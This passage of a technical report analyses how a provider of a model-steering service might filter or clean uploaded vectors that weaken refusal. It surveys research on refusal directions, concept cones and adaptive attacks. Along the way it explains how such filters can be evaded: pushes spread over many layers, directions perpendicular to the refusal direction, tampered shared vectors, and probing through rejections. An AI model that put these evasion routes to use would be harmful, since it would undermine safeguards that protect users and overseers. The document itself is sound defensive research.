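|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (400 features) | 13.5% | 14.2% | 17.0% |
| Middle (800 features) | 16.3% | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| Largest (1,600 features) | 20.9% | 41.4% | 49.6% |

The percentages are harmful compliance rates. At the largest change, the rebuilt direction was almost as effective as the original and about twice as effective as switching off the same features. The second judge's figures were mostly lower, but the three methods ranked in the same order at every amount of change. Combining features with suitable weights can therefore matter more than having access to them one by one. Switching off one feature at a time never raised harmful compliance above 4%.

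These were the features closest to refusal, which a careful provider would delete first, so the experiment doesn't test the features that would remain available to users. It does give a sense of the numbers involved. The top 400, 800 and 1,600 features could reproduce 0.68, 0.75 and 0.84 of the refusal direction's length. In a model with Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions, random sets of the same sizes would reproduce about 0.33, 0.47 and 0.67. So removing the features closest to refusal makes a big difference to a user limited to a few hundred sliders, but much less to one who can set thousands. A provider would probably find much the same features with any of the six test sets, since 671 features appeared in the top 800 for all three sets that Luo and colleagues compared.

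The results for other models are less clear. Switching off features was far more effective than steering in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, but the researchers compared it only with steering at every layer in those models. After they switched off 1,600 features in Gemma-2-2B, one judge rated 47.7% of answers as harmful and the second rated 0.8% as harmful. The model's score on school mathematics also collapsed. A provider that tests its restrictions on a small model with a single judge could be badly wrong about how they will work on a larger one.

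Luo and colleagues also tried strengthening refusal in the 9B model. At the largest change they compared, amplifying the refusal features cut the model's mathematics score from 70% to 4%, while adding the refusal direction left it at 68%. A provider that wants to let developers make a model more cautious would do better to offer a one-way control on r than sliders for the refusal features.

Apparently no one has published an experiment that rebuilds a deleted refusal feature through a restricted slider interface, so the case that users could do it is mathematical. The nearest result is in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, where Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) had full access to the model and found that behaviour suppressed by holding certain features fixed could return, mainly through the part of the activation that the SAE leaves unexplained. A provider could run the missing experiment itself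 by deleting the features closest to r and measuring how much refusal the remaining features can remove within the limits it plans to set.

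## Rejecting or cleaning vectors that point against refusal

When a user uploads a vector, the provider can measure how far it points against the provider's own estimate of the refusal direction r. The provider can then reject the vector or subtract the part that points against r.

### The two algorithms

The projection filter measures how closely the user's vector aligns with −r, the direction away from refusal. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the cosine similarity is

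c = −(v · r̂) / |v|

and the provider rejects v if c exceeds a threshold τ (tau). A negative coefficient reverses the push, so the provider has to run this check on αv, the vector that reaches the model.

Orthogonalisation accepts every vector but changes it first:

v′ = v − (v · r̂) r̂

In the toy model, v = (0.6, 0, −0.8) and r̂ = (0, 0, 1). With a positive coefficient, c is 0.8, so any reasonable filter would reject the vector. Orthogonalisation removes the −0.8 and leaves (0.6, 0, 0), which is perpendicular to r. The formula gives the same result if r points away from refusal, as it does in some papers, because r̂ appears in it twice and the sign change cancels.

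Cleaning also shortens the vector. A vector of length 1 with cosine c keeps a length of √(1 − c²), which is 99.5% at c = 0.1, 87% at 0.5 and 60% at 0.8. A provider may want to stretch the cleaned vector back to its old length, as Li and Kasneci (2026) do in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, so that the user's coefficient means what it did before. This is harmless when the overlap is small. But at c = 0.99 only 14% of the length remains, and restoring it multiplies the rest of the vector by seven. A provider that rescales should therefore limit the stretch or reject vectors that consist almost entirely of a push against refusal.

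### Choosing the threshold

The filter above is one-sided, meaning it rejects only vectors that point against refusal. A two-sided filter rejects any vector whose overlap with r exceeds τ in either direction, so it also stops users from making the model refuse more. This protects users from an over-cautious model but does little for safety. When cleaning vectors, a provider can likewise subtract the overlap in both directions or only when it points against refusal.

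Li and Kasneci found that, in Llama-3.1-8B, adding a steering vector v and subtracting it could both weaken refusal. Under one type of jailbreak prompt, harmful compliance rose by an average of 30 percentage points in one direction and 24 in the other. A one-sided filter must accept at least one of v and −v, whatever its threshold, because their cosines with r have opposite signs. A two-sided filter would reject both if their overlap with r were large enough.

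A threshold of 0.10 is lax compared with the overlap that chance produces. In 4,096 dimensions, chance overlap has a standard deviation of 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. The threshold is therefore 6.4 standard deviations from zero, and fewer than one random vector in ten billion would exceed it on the harmful side. A vector at 0.09 would pass, even though an overlap nearly six standard deviations from zero is very unlikely to be an accident. Lowering τ to four standard deviations, about 0.06, would still reject only about three random vectors in 100,000.

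The vectors people want to use aren't random, though. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, made vectors for four simple attributes (Spanish, French, lowercase and bold text) in each of two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. All eight had an overlap with r of 0.10 or less in magnitude. A threshold of 0.10 would accept them all, but a much tighter one might reject harmless vectors such as those for bold text. A provider therefore needs to choose τ by measuring a good collection of legitimate vectors. The overlap expected by chance gives only the lowest threshold that would work if no useful vector overlapped with refusal.

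### How well overlap predicts harm

The best evidence that this measurement is worth making comes from Li and colleagues, who tested six chat models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used the contrastive method to make vectors for nine behaviours not explicitly about refusal, including sycophancy, hallucination and a survival instinct. They then gave each steered model 100 harmful requests, first as written and then inside each of two simple jailbreak templates, and a language model judged the answers.

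Steering raised harmful compliance by as much as 57 points and lowered it by as much as 50. A behaviour's name was a poor predictor of how its vector would affect refusal. Sycophancy vectors generally weakened refusal, as one might expect, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems strengthened it.

The overlap with r was a much better guide. For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated how much harmful compliance rose per unit of coefficient between the strongest negative and strongest positive settings. They then fitted a straight line for each model:

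rise per unit of coefficient = γ₀ + γ₁ × cos(v, r) + error

If pointing against refusal does harm, γ₁ should be negative. The table gives the share of the variation between vectors that the line explains.

| Model | Plain requests | First jailbreak template | Second jailbreak template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90% | 87% | 94% |
| Gemma 7B | 85% | 87% | 64% |
| Qwen 7B | 92% | 85% | 88% |
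| Qwen 14B | 61% | 91% | 98% |
| Qwen 32B | 84% | 88% | 91% |

Li and colleagues emphasise the middle column, where overlap explains at least 85% of the variation in five models and almost none in Qwen 3B. Qwen 3B may not be an exception, because steering under that template changed its harmful compliance by only 1.4 points on average, which left very little variation to explain. With the second template, where steering had more effect, overlap explained 88%. Each fit seems to use only nine vectors, so differences of a few percentage points between models mean little.

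The slope, γ₁, matters more for setting a threshold. With the first template, it is −37 in Llama 2 7B and −193 in Qwen 32B. Compared with a perpendicular vector, a vector with a cosine of 0.10 with −r would therefore raise harmful compliance by about 4 points per unit of coefficient in Llama 2 7B and 19 in Qwen 32B. The same τ thus allows an increase about five times as large in Qwen 32B.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. Their results support this under the jailbreak templates, but for plain requests γ₁ stays between −20 and −29 in all four sizes of Qwen. Some of the difference may come from the length of the vectors, which cosine ignores. Li and Kasneci trained on smaller coefficients in Qwen 14B because activations are larger at the layer they steered, and vectors made by subtracting larger activations are probably longer. Whatever the cause,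 a provider should calibrate τ on the model it serves, using harmful requests that include jailbreaks. A threshold that seems safe for plain requests could be much too loose when a user combines steering with a jailbreak.

### How much safety cleaning restores

Li and colleagues subtracted the overlap from all their vectors, but most of the harm remained, even though overlap predicts harm well. Averaged over the three kinds of request, cleaning reduced the size of the change in harmful compliance by 11% in Qwen 3B and by 15% to 25% in the other models. In Qwen 14B with the first jailbreak template, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

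These two findings are compatible if vectors that point against r also tend to disturb refusal in other ways. The overlap is then a good sign that a vector is dangerous but accounts for only part of the danger. When the overlap is large, this favors rejecting the vector over cleaning it, because rejection also removes the other harmful parts. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more directions than r and later layers may recreate a push against refusal after the provider has removed it.

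Aidakhmetov and colleagues had much more success with the same formula. They showed that someone who shares a steering vector can tamper with the texts used to make it so that the vector still works as advertised but also weakens refusal. The tampered vectors had average cosines of 0.22 to 0.59 with −r and produced harmful compliance rates of 20% to 55%. The untampered vectors produced rates below 11% in seven of the eight pairs of model and attribute, and 25% in the eighth.

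Aidakhmetov and colleagues then estimated r from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and subtracted it from each tampered vector. They measured the result as

share recovered = (tampered − cleaned) / (tampered − untampered)

where each term is a harmful compliance rate. Cleaning recovered about 82% of the lost safety on average, and in three pairs it brought the rate down to or below that of the untampered vector. The intended effect hardly suffered. The share of harmless answers with the requested language or format changed by at most 9 points in any pair, and the average change was close to zero. Cleaning an untampered vector also made very little difference in the seven pairs where that vector worked properly, so a provider could clean every formatting vector without first deciding which ones to suspect.

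The difference between 82% and Li and colleagues' much smaller figures comes partly from differences in measurement. Li and Kasneci offer a closer comparison. They tested vectors for three behaviours that respond well to steering (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness), each with plain harmful requests and six types of jailbreak. The table shows average harmful compliance rates. The "share recovered" column applies Aidakhmetov and colleagues' formula to Li and Kasneci's figures, using the unsteered model as the starting point.

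| Model | No steering | Original vector | After subtracting r | Share recovered | After subtracting a learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 13% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 45% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 15% | 2.3% |

Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of model doesn't explain the gap. The more likely reason is how the vectors became harmful. Aidakhmetov and colleagues deliberately tampered with vectors to increase their alignment with −r, and cleaning subtracts exactly that. Nobody designed Li and Kasneci's vectors to do harm, and their side effects evidently involve more than r. Cleaning therefore works best when an attacker has targeted the same direction that the provider removes.

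The last column shows that more of the harm can be removed. Li and Kasneci's method learns a separate direction q for each steering vector and subtracts that instead of r. It adjusts q to make the steered model refuse harmful requests as readily as possible, within two limits. The vector's intended effect may change only slightly, and the model may not refuse more harmless requests than it did without steering. Both limits were necessary. Without the second, false refusals for one vector in Llama rose by 13 points over the unsteered model, and without either they rose by 50.

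With the limits in place, the side effects were modest. The vectors' intended effect was about 105% of its original strength in Qwen 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen 14B. False refusals on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones were at most about 4 points higher than with the original vectors. Scores on tests of general ability changed little.

Learning q takes much more work than subtracting r, which is one line of arithmetic. It took about 90 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor for each vector in the smaller two models. It also used 1,844 harmful prompts, 1,000 borderline harmless ones, and another 800 or 900 that bring out the behaviour in question. A provider could find that last group only if it knew what an uploaded vector was for. The method may suit a company that offers a fixed set of vectors, but it is impractical for a service that receives thousands of uploads a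 day.

A compromise that takes less work is to learn a few directions in advance and average them. Li and Kasneci tried this in Qwen 7B by subtracting the average of their three learned directions from a sycophancy vector they hadn't used to make that average. The original vector raised harmful compliance by 10.6 points over the unsteered model, and the cleaned one raised it by 4.7. That is a good result for little extra effort, though it comes from one vector in one model.

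### An attacker who knows the threshold

All these tests of cleaning used vectors made without regard to the defence. Aidakhmetov and colleagues ran a small experiment on adaptive attacks, which take the filter into account. They chose the pair in which tampering had done the most damage, lowercase text in Llama-3.1-8B, and repeated the attack while keeping the vector's cosine with −r below a fixed limit.

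| Vector | Cosine with −r | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 0.007 | 4.3% |
| Tampered, limit of 0.10 | at most 0.10 | 5.7% |
| Tampered, limit of 0.30 | 0.21 | 8.3% |
| Tampered, no limit | 0.48 | 55% |

At a limit of 0.10, the attack produced 1.4 more harmful answers per hundred requests than the untampered vector, compared with about 51 more without the limit. The vector still produced lowercase text in 87% of harmless answers, so the tampering had not broken it. Aidakhmetov and colleagues conclude that the filter is robust to the adaptive attacker in this pair.

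That is fair for the attacker they tested, but this attacker aimed only to increase alignment with −r. Once the filter limits that alignment, the attacker has little left to gain and no other way to look for harm. The experiment doesn't cover a user who tries to weaken refusal through another direction, or who judges each attempt by the model's answers. It also restricted the attacker to small, plausible edits to a set of texts, while a user who uploads a vector directly can choose all d numbers.

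With the looser limit of 0.30, the attack reached a cosine of only 0.21, compared with 0.48 with no limit. Something other than the threshold evidently constrained it, perhaps the search getting stuck, so the 8.3% doesn't show what a vector at 0.30 would do. Among the eight original attacks, the least aligned vector had an average cosine of 0.22, and every attack raised harmful compliance by at least 19 points. An overlap of about 0.2 was therefore fairly harmless in one case and seriously harmful in another, so any threshold that high is hard to defend.

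Li and Kasneci's results show a limit of filtering vectors by their overlap with r. After they removed the component along r from their vectors, the cosine was zero, so the vectors would have passed at any threshold. In Qwen 14B, the average harmful compliance rate was still 18.8%, about twice the unsteered rate, even though nobody had designed the vectors to evade a filter. A low overlap with r rules out only one way of weakening refusal, so a provider needs other evidence before calling a vector safe.

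Since each rejection hints at where r lies, the provider should also limit how many rejected vectors a user can submit.

### Pushes that grow after the check

The formulas so far compare one vector with one direction at one layer. This check can miss steering that weakens refusal, because the model continues computing after that layer and users may be able to steer at several layers.

Suppose a user may steer at 20 layers and uploads a vector of length 1 for each, every one with a cosine of 0.09 with −r. All 20 pass a threshold of 0.10. If each layer carries the earlier pushes forward unchanged, and the rest of each vector is perpendicular to the rest of every other, the total push against refusal is 20 × 0.09 = 1.8. The combined vector has a length of about 4.8, so its cosine with −r is

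1.8 / 4.8 ≈ 0.37

which is nearly four times the threshold. It is the same arithmetic that lets many weakly overlapping sliders rebuild a direction.

A provider can close most of this gap by adding each layer's new vector to the earlier ones and comparing the total with the refusal direction for that layer. The provider needs a separate r for every layer where users may steer, since the model may represent refusal along different directions at different depths. The total only approximates the vectors' combined effect, because vectors added at earlier layers also change what later layers compute.

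Those reactions are the second gap. The cleaned toy vector (0.6, 0, 0) is perpendicular to r. With a coefficient of 2, it raises the first number in the activation by 1.2 and leaves the third, the component along r, unchanged. If a later layer adds −0.5 times the first number to the third, the user's push lowers the refusal component by an extra 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, even though the provider removed the whole overlap at the steered layer.

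A transformer has many such connections. One of the earlier studies traced refusal back to features such as "sexual content", which suggests that refusal depends on them in roughly this way. If the push is small, its effect on refusal in later layers depends on how much the vector overlaps with the directions that those layers convert into r. These directions vary with the prompt, so a provider can't rely on one fixed list of them. It can instead run the model on some harmful prompts with and without the vector, and measure how the component along r changes at later layers.

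Li and colleagues propose that such reactions help explain why cleaning recovered so little, but they didn't measure them. Research on other tasks shows that later layers respond to interventions on earlier ones. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed a layer's output, later layers partly compensated for the loss, most strongly in the middle of the network. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes the compensation to existing connections and reports that it follows an approximately linear rule. According to that paper, one can predict the strength of the response from how well the directions that later parts read match those that earlier parts write.

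If the same is true of refusal, a provider could partly calculate, before running the model, how a perpendicular push will spread. The evidence is limited, since the 2026 paper studied only a true-or-false question with a one-token answer. Later layers could also compensate in a way that helps the provider, by restoring some of the refusal that a user's vector has removed. The provider would have to test the model in question to find out which effect is larger.

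### Legitimate vectors that overlap with refusal

Random vectors almost never exceed a threshold of 0.10, so a filter's false rejections come from vectors that do overlap with refusal but have a legitimate purpose. The clearest example is a vector for reducing over-refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes steering a model towards compliance so that it refuses fewer harmless requests, which a company might want for a medical or legal assistant. Such a vector points away from refusal, so a filter would reject it, and cleaning would remove much of what makes it work. As with a blocklist, the provider can't separate the vector's useful effect from its dangerous one.

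Other vectors point against refusal by accident. In Li and colleagues' tests, the self-awareness vector did so strongly, and adding it made the Qwen models refuse fewer requests, both harmful and harmless. A provider would have good reason to reject this vector even if a researcher uploaded it to study how models talk about themselves.

Two-sided filters create further false rejections. Li and colleagues found that sycophancy vectors point against refusal, so subtracting one to make a model less sycophantic also pushes it towards refusal. A two-sided filter would reject this if the overlap were large enough, whereas a one-sided filter allows it. But pushing a model towards refusal can make it refuse harmless requests. In the Qwen models, a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights happened to point towards refusal, and adding it sharply increased these false refusals.

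Even a purely stylistic vector can weaken refusal. Li and Kasneci made one for shorter answers in Qwen 7B, and it raised average harmful compliance by 8 points. They don't report its overlap with r, so it is unclear whether a filter would have caught it. Their learned correction brought harmful compliance 12 points below the unsteered rate and kept the answers just as short. Ninety minutes of computing is not much for a popular vector like this, and the provider could do it once and offer the corrected version to everyone.

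The drawbacks of rejecting and cleaning uploaded vectors suggest using both methods. If the overlap is small, cleaning changes the vector by about half a percent of its length, and the user loses almost nothing. If the overlap is large, it is better for the provider to reject the vector, because cleaning would leave little of its intended effect and what remains may also weaken refusal. Researchers need to know when the provider has cleaned a vector, since otherwise they will publish results for one they didn't use. A notice that the vector has changed is enough, and it reveals less about r than the exact amount removed would.

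## How many refusal directions a provider would have to block

The projection filter compares a user's vector with a single direction, r. If other directions also control refusal, a vector can suppress refusal through one of them while avoiding r. The provider would then have to list every such direction, because a user could exploit any that the list left out.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for such directions in seven chat models: four sizes of Qwen2.5, two of Gemma 2, and Llama 3 8B. Arditi and colleagues had computed r as the difference between two averages, whereas Wollschläger and colleagues searched for any direction that met two conditions. Adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without much change to its answers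 to harmless ones.

The best single direction found was slightly more effective than r. Subtracting it, as a fixed steering vector can, gave an average harmful compliance rate of 70% across the seven models, compared with 66% for subtracting r. A provider that computes r with the standard formula therefore gets a good refusal direction, though not always the strongest.

They then looked for whole regions of refusal directions, which they call concept cones. A cone starts from k perpendicular directions of length 1, b₁ to b_k, and contains every combination

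λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_kb_k, where no λ is negative

Every direction in the cone should control refusal. The weights can't be negative because a combination with a negative weight would push against refusal along one direction while pushing towards it along another.

Suppose the toy model has a two-dimensional cone of refusal directions with b₁ = r = (0, 0, 1) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0). The cone also contains combinations of the two, such as (0, 0.6, 0.8). A user uploads v = (0.6, −0.8, 0). Its cosine with r is zero, so a filter on r accepts it at any threshold, and orthogonalising it against r leaves it unchanged. But its cosine with b₂ is −0.8, so it still steers strongly against refusal.

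Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models. They tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and measuring harmful compliance after removing each one. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, and this began at fewer dimensions in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped markedly at the fifth dimension. Larger models seem to support larger cones, perhaps because their residual streams have more dimensions (5,120 in the largest Qwen model they tested and 1,536 in the smallest).

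Directions in the same cone aren't interchangeable. In Gemma 2 2B, trying a few directions from the four-dimensional cone overcame more refusals than making the same number of attempts with one direction. The advantage disappeared with many attempts, when random variation between answers mattered more. An adaptive user who has found one gap in a filter may therefore benefit from finding another.

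### Perpendicular directions can still affect each other

If refusal directions perpendicular to r worked only by changing r later in the model, a provider could monitor r at later layers and ignore the other directions. Wollschläger and colleagues removed one such direction from the activations and found that the activations' alignment with r fell in later layers. Removing r had a similar effect on alignment with the other direction. As in the earlier toy example, later layers can turn a change along one direction into a change along the other.

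They therefore introduced a stricter test, under which two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. The test accounts for the effects of later layers as well as the geometry at one layer.

Several refusal directions came close to passing this test, both against r and against one another. Each new direction tended to be less effective than the last, but all of them raised harmful compliance well above the level for random directions. The decline might mean that a model has only a few independent refusal directions, or that the search became harder because each new direction had to be independent of all the earlier ones. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

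Harmful compliance rose as the researchers removed more of the independent directions together from Gemma 2 2B. Removing four led to more compliance than removing r alone, and removing further directions added little. Removing several versions of r measured at different layers did not produce a similar increase, so the independent directions seem to capture parts of refusal that r does not.

This weakens a provider's check on later layers. Running the model and watching r will catch a vector that eventually changes r, but it can miss one that acts through an independent direction. The provider would have to know about that direction and watch it too. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that other refusal regions may remain undiscovered, partly because they used the same target answers in every search.

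### Different reasons to refuse

Refusal directions also vary with the reason for refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the directions for 11 kinds of refusal typically have cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, though some pairs are nearly perpendicular. The safety-related directions are more alike. If one of these directions has a cosine of 0.5 with r, any reasonable filter will reject a vector pointing in the opposite direction. Orthogonalisation is less effective because it removes only the part of that vector along r, which leaves a perpendicular part with 87% of the original length.

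The prompts used to compute r also matter. The same researchers removed the direction for each kind of refusal and tested the model on harmful requests from all the kinds. In Gemma-2-9B, removing any single-category direction overcame at most about 14% of the refusals. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds overcame 81%, and the mixture was also the most effective in the Qwen and Llama models. A provider that computes r from a narrow set of prompts could therefore miss much of what a broader set would capture with the same number of dimensions.

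Some refusals have little to do with harmful content, such as refusals to reveal the system prompt (the provider's hidden instructions). *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compared these with refusals of harmful requests in Gemma-2-9B and found that the directions for the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.25. Switching off the features associated with harmful content reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, while refusals of questions about the model itself stayed at 100%. Switching off the self-reference features had roughly the opposite effect.

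That result rests on only 10 to 20 test prompts per category, and it partly reflects how the model worded its refusals. With the self-reference features turned off, the model often replaced a formal refusal with a vague deflection and disclosed little more than before. When the harmful-content direction was added to questions about the model itself, the model still refused, but it spoke of danger and illegality. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly reports that directions specific to one type of refusal change the reason the model gives. A provider doesn't need to block a direction that affects only the wording, so it should test whether each candidate direction changes what the model discloses.

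A more important candidate is the model's recognition of harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction in three small chat models by measuring activations at the last word of the user's request. They measured refusal at the end of the whole prompt. To separate the two, they gave the models a harmless request and asked whether it could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to make the models answer yes, while steering along the refusal direction tended to make them answer no, as though they were declining to help.

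Steering against harmfulness might weaken refusal without targeting r, as turning down a feature for a harmful subject might. Whether a filter on r would reject such a vector depends on its threshold. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between harmfulness and refusal in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. At that cosine, a threshold of 0.10 would reject a vector pointing straight against harmfulness and a threshold of 0.20 would accept it, while orthogonalising the vector against r would leave almost 99% of its length. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions differ more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, so a provider that wants to protect the model's recognition of harmfulness may need to block several directions.

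### The case for one main direction

There is good evidence that one direction still controls most of a model's refusal behavior. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly. It counts the dimensions needed to turn refusal both on and off, stopping when further dimensions add little. One dimension was enough for refusals of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Removing three or five dimensions from the Qwen model began to make its text incoherent.

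When an instruction told the model to refuse everything, including harmless questions, even five dimensions failed to control its refusals reliably. A provider mainly worried about harmful content can largely ignore this, but it would matter to a business that uses instructions to stop its assistant from discussing certain subjects.

Other studies also find a dominant direction. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how safety training changed Llama 3 8B. They found one main refusal direction and smaller directions that strengthen or weaken it, which represent features such as role-play and hypothetical stories. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations for refused harmful requests vary more along their leading direction than activations for wrongly refused harmless requests do. Describing the activations for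 harmless requests takes substantially more directions.

These results are compatible with concept cones because Wang and colleagues measured how many directions someone needs to control refusal, not how many different directions would each be enough. A provider needs to know the second number. Wang and colleagues also found several directions that are each enough, since three ways of analysing the same activations gave distinct directions with comparable control. If all of these have a large cosine with r, a filter on r covers them. But Wollschläger and colleagues found effective directions perpendicular to r, which that filter would miss.

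A provider should block r first because users are most likely to find it and it is among the most effective directions. Blocking each further direction probably prevents less harm than blocking the one before, but having one strong direction doesn't mean the provider can safely ignore the others.

### Why refusal is so concentrated

The number of refusal directions may depend partly on how developers train a model to refuse. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studies this in a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Refusals in training data often begin with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". Labunets argues that this repetition pushes activations for many different harmful requests in much the same direction.

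He measured the spread with stable rank. For each harmful prompt, he took its activation minus the average harmless activation, and put these differences together in a matrix. Its stable rank is

(sum of the squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

where the singular values measure how strongly the differences extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If they all lie on one line, the stable rank is 1. If they extend equally along five directions, it is 5. In the original model it was about 1 to 3, even with 60 prompts, so refusal was highly concentrated.

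The stable rank of the training examples' opening words is 1 divided by the share of examples that use the most common opening. It is 1 if every refusal starts with the same word, and 16 if 16 openings are equally common. Labunets predicted that some of this variety would carry over into the activations. To test this, he trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings, and compared the copies once each refused about 60% of the questions. Copies trained on more varied openings tended to have a higher stable rank in their activations and to lose fewer refusals when he removed r.

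Spreading refusal over several directions could make steering attacks less effective, but it would also make filtering harder. If refusal spreads equally over k perpendicular directions, a steering vector of length 1 that opposes them all equally pushes by only 1/√k along each. With k = 16, that is a quarter of the push from an attack on a single direction. But the provider would then have 16 directions to block, and a filter that checks only one would cover much less of the danger. Labunets didn't test attacks on several directions at once and considers varied wording unlikely to be a complete defence. The experiment also used one small model and artificial refusals.

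### Refusal in the model's written reasoning

Yang and colleagues measured how much refusal depends on a model's written reasoning. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 100 harmful requests that it refused without steering. They steered the model against refusal and varied the reasoning that preceded its answers.

| Reasoning | Steering while writing the answer | Harmful compliance rate |
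|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% or 43%, depending on where they measured r |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

The original reasoning evidently protected the refusal, since steering was much more effective without it. But an ordinary steering service would steer the reasoning as well as the answer, so 94% is the most relevant figure. A provider could lower the risk by applying the user's vector only to the answer. In this experiment, that would have cut harmful compliance to around 40%, but it would also stop researchers from studying how steering affects reasoning.

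The last row is harder to deal with because reasoning written under steering still led to harmful answers about half the time after the steering had stopped, when there was no vector to filter. If users can edit the reasoning or carry it over from an earlier request, the provider has to check the text itself. Yang and colleagues tested only one model and didn't establish which parts of the reasoning caused the change, so the percentages may be quite different elsewhere.

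### Filtering against several directions at once

A provider with a list of directions can extend both the projection filter and orthogonalisation. It first converts the list into k perpendicular directions of length 1, b₁ to b_k, that span the same subspace. Without this step, it would count the overlap between similar directions more than once. The vector's overlap with the blocked subspace is

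c = √[(v·b₁)² + (v·b₂)² + … + (v·b_k)²] / |v|

and the provider rejects v if c exceeds τ. To clean the vector, it subtracts every blocked component:

v′ = v − (v·b₁)b₁ − (v·b₂)b₂ − … − (v·b_k)b_k

Checking the combined overlap is stricter than checking each direction separately. A vector that has an overlap of 0.09 with each of ten perpendicular directions would pass ten separate checks with a limit of 0.10, but its combined overlap is 0.09 × √10, or about 0.28.

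The drawback of blocking a larger subspace is that ordinary vectors also overlap with it more. A random vector spreads its squared length evenly over d dimensions on average, so a share k/d of it falls in the k blocked dimensions. Its typical overlap is therefore √(k/d), the formula that *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* uses as its baseline for chance. The table shows how this overlap grows in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

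| Blocked dimensions (k) | Typical overlap of a random vector | Random vectors rejected at τ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | Fewer than one in a billion |
| 5 | 0.035 | About one in 10 million |
| 20 | 0.070 | About 4 in 1,000 |
| 41 | 0.100 | About half |
| 100 | 0.156 | Practically all |

Blocking a five-dimensional cone therefore has almost no effect by this measure, while blocking 100 dimensions makes a threshold of 0.10 unusable. A provider can block more dimensions in a larger model. With 8,192 dimensions, random vectors reach a typical overlap of 0.10 when 82 dimensions are blocked.

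If the provider knows the edges of a concept cone, it can count only the components of a user's vector that point against refusal. About half of a random vector's components will point the other way, so this halves the vector's expected squared overlap and doubles the number of directions at which that overlap reaches 0.10. Users could also still steer the model to be more cautious. This method requires each bᵢ to point towards refusal, which an ordinary set of perpendicular directions doesn't guarantee.

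Blocking refusal directions will generally remove more of a useful vector than of a random one. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports a persona vector whose cosine with refusal is −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, while the cosines for random vectors stay below 0.05 in magnitude. Removing r alone from the Qwen vector would leave 96% of its length. In the extreme case where the vector overlapped just as much with nine other blocked directions, removing all ten would leave only 46%. A random vector would keep 99.9% of its length after losing the same ten dimensions.

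Removing refusal directions from a user's steering vector is less disruptive than removing them from the model's own activations, which caused the incoherence that Wang and colleagues saw. Orthogonalisation changes only what the user adds, so if it removes the entire vector, the model runs unsteered.

Raising the threshold as k grows would let ordinary vectors through again, but it could also let harmful ones through. With 100 blocked dimensions, a threshold of 0.20 accepts nearly all random vectors, but it also accepts a vector whose entire overlap of 0.20 is with −r. Overlaps of about that size were seriously harmful in some of the earlier tests. A provider can avoid this by keeping a strict threshold for r and setting a looser one for the whole subspace.

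Computing a refusal subspace is no longer a serious obstacle. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) describes a method that takes seconds on Qwen models, including reasoning models. It is still unclear how the subspaces found by different methods relate to one another. A provider with an SAE could also use the span of the features closest to r, as *EmoRSS* (2026) does in a study of over-refusal. The provider would have to keep the number of features small, because a random vector would typically have an overlap of 0.33 with the span of the 400 features closest to refusal in Gemma-2-9B.

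Blocking a five-dimensional refusal cone, one direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, and a few directions for harmfulness would remove about 20 dimensions, or fewer if they overlap. A provider can reasonably block that many as long as it checks the effect on the vectors its users want, but it can't be sure that those 20 include every direction that matters.

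## Harmless-looking directions that still weaken refusal

A provider that uses a blocklist or a projection filter has to recognise a dangerous direction before anyone steers with it. But some directions that weaken refusal have a harmless-sounding label or none, and barely overlap with r.

### Random directions and ordinary features

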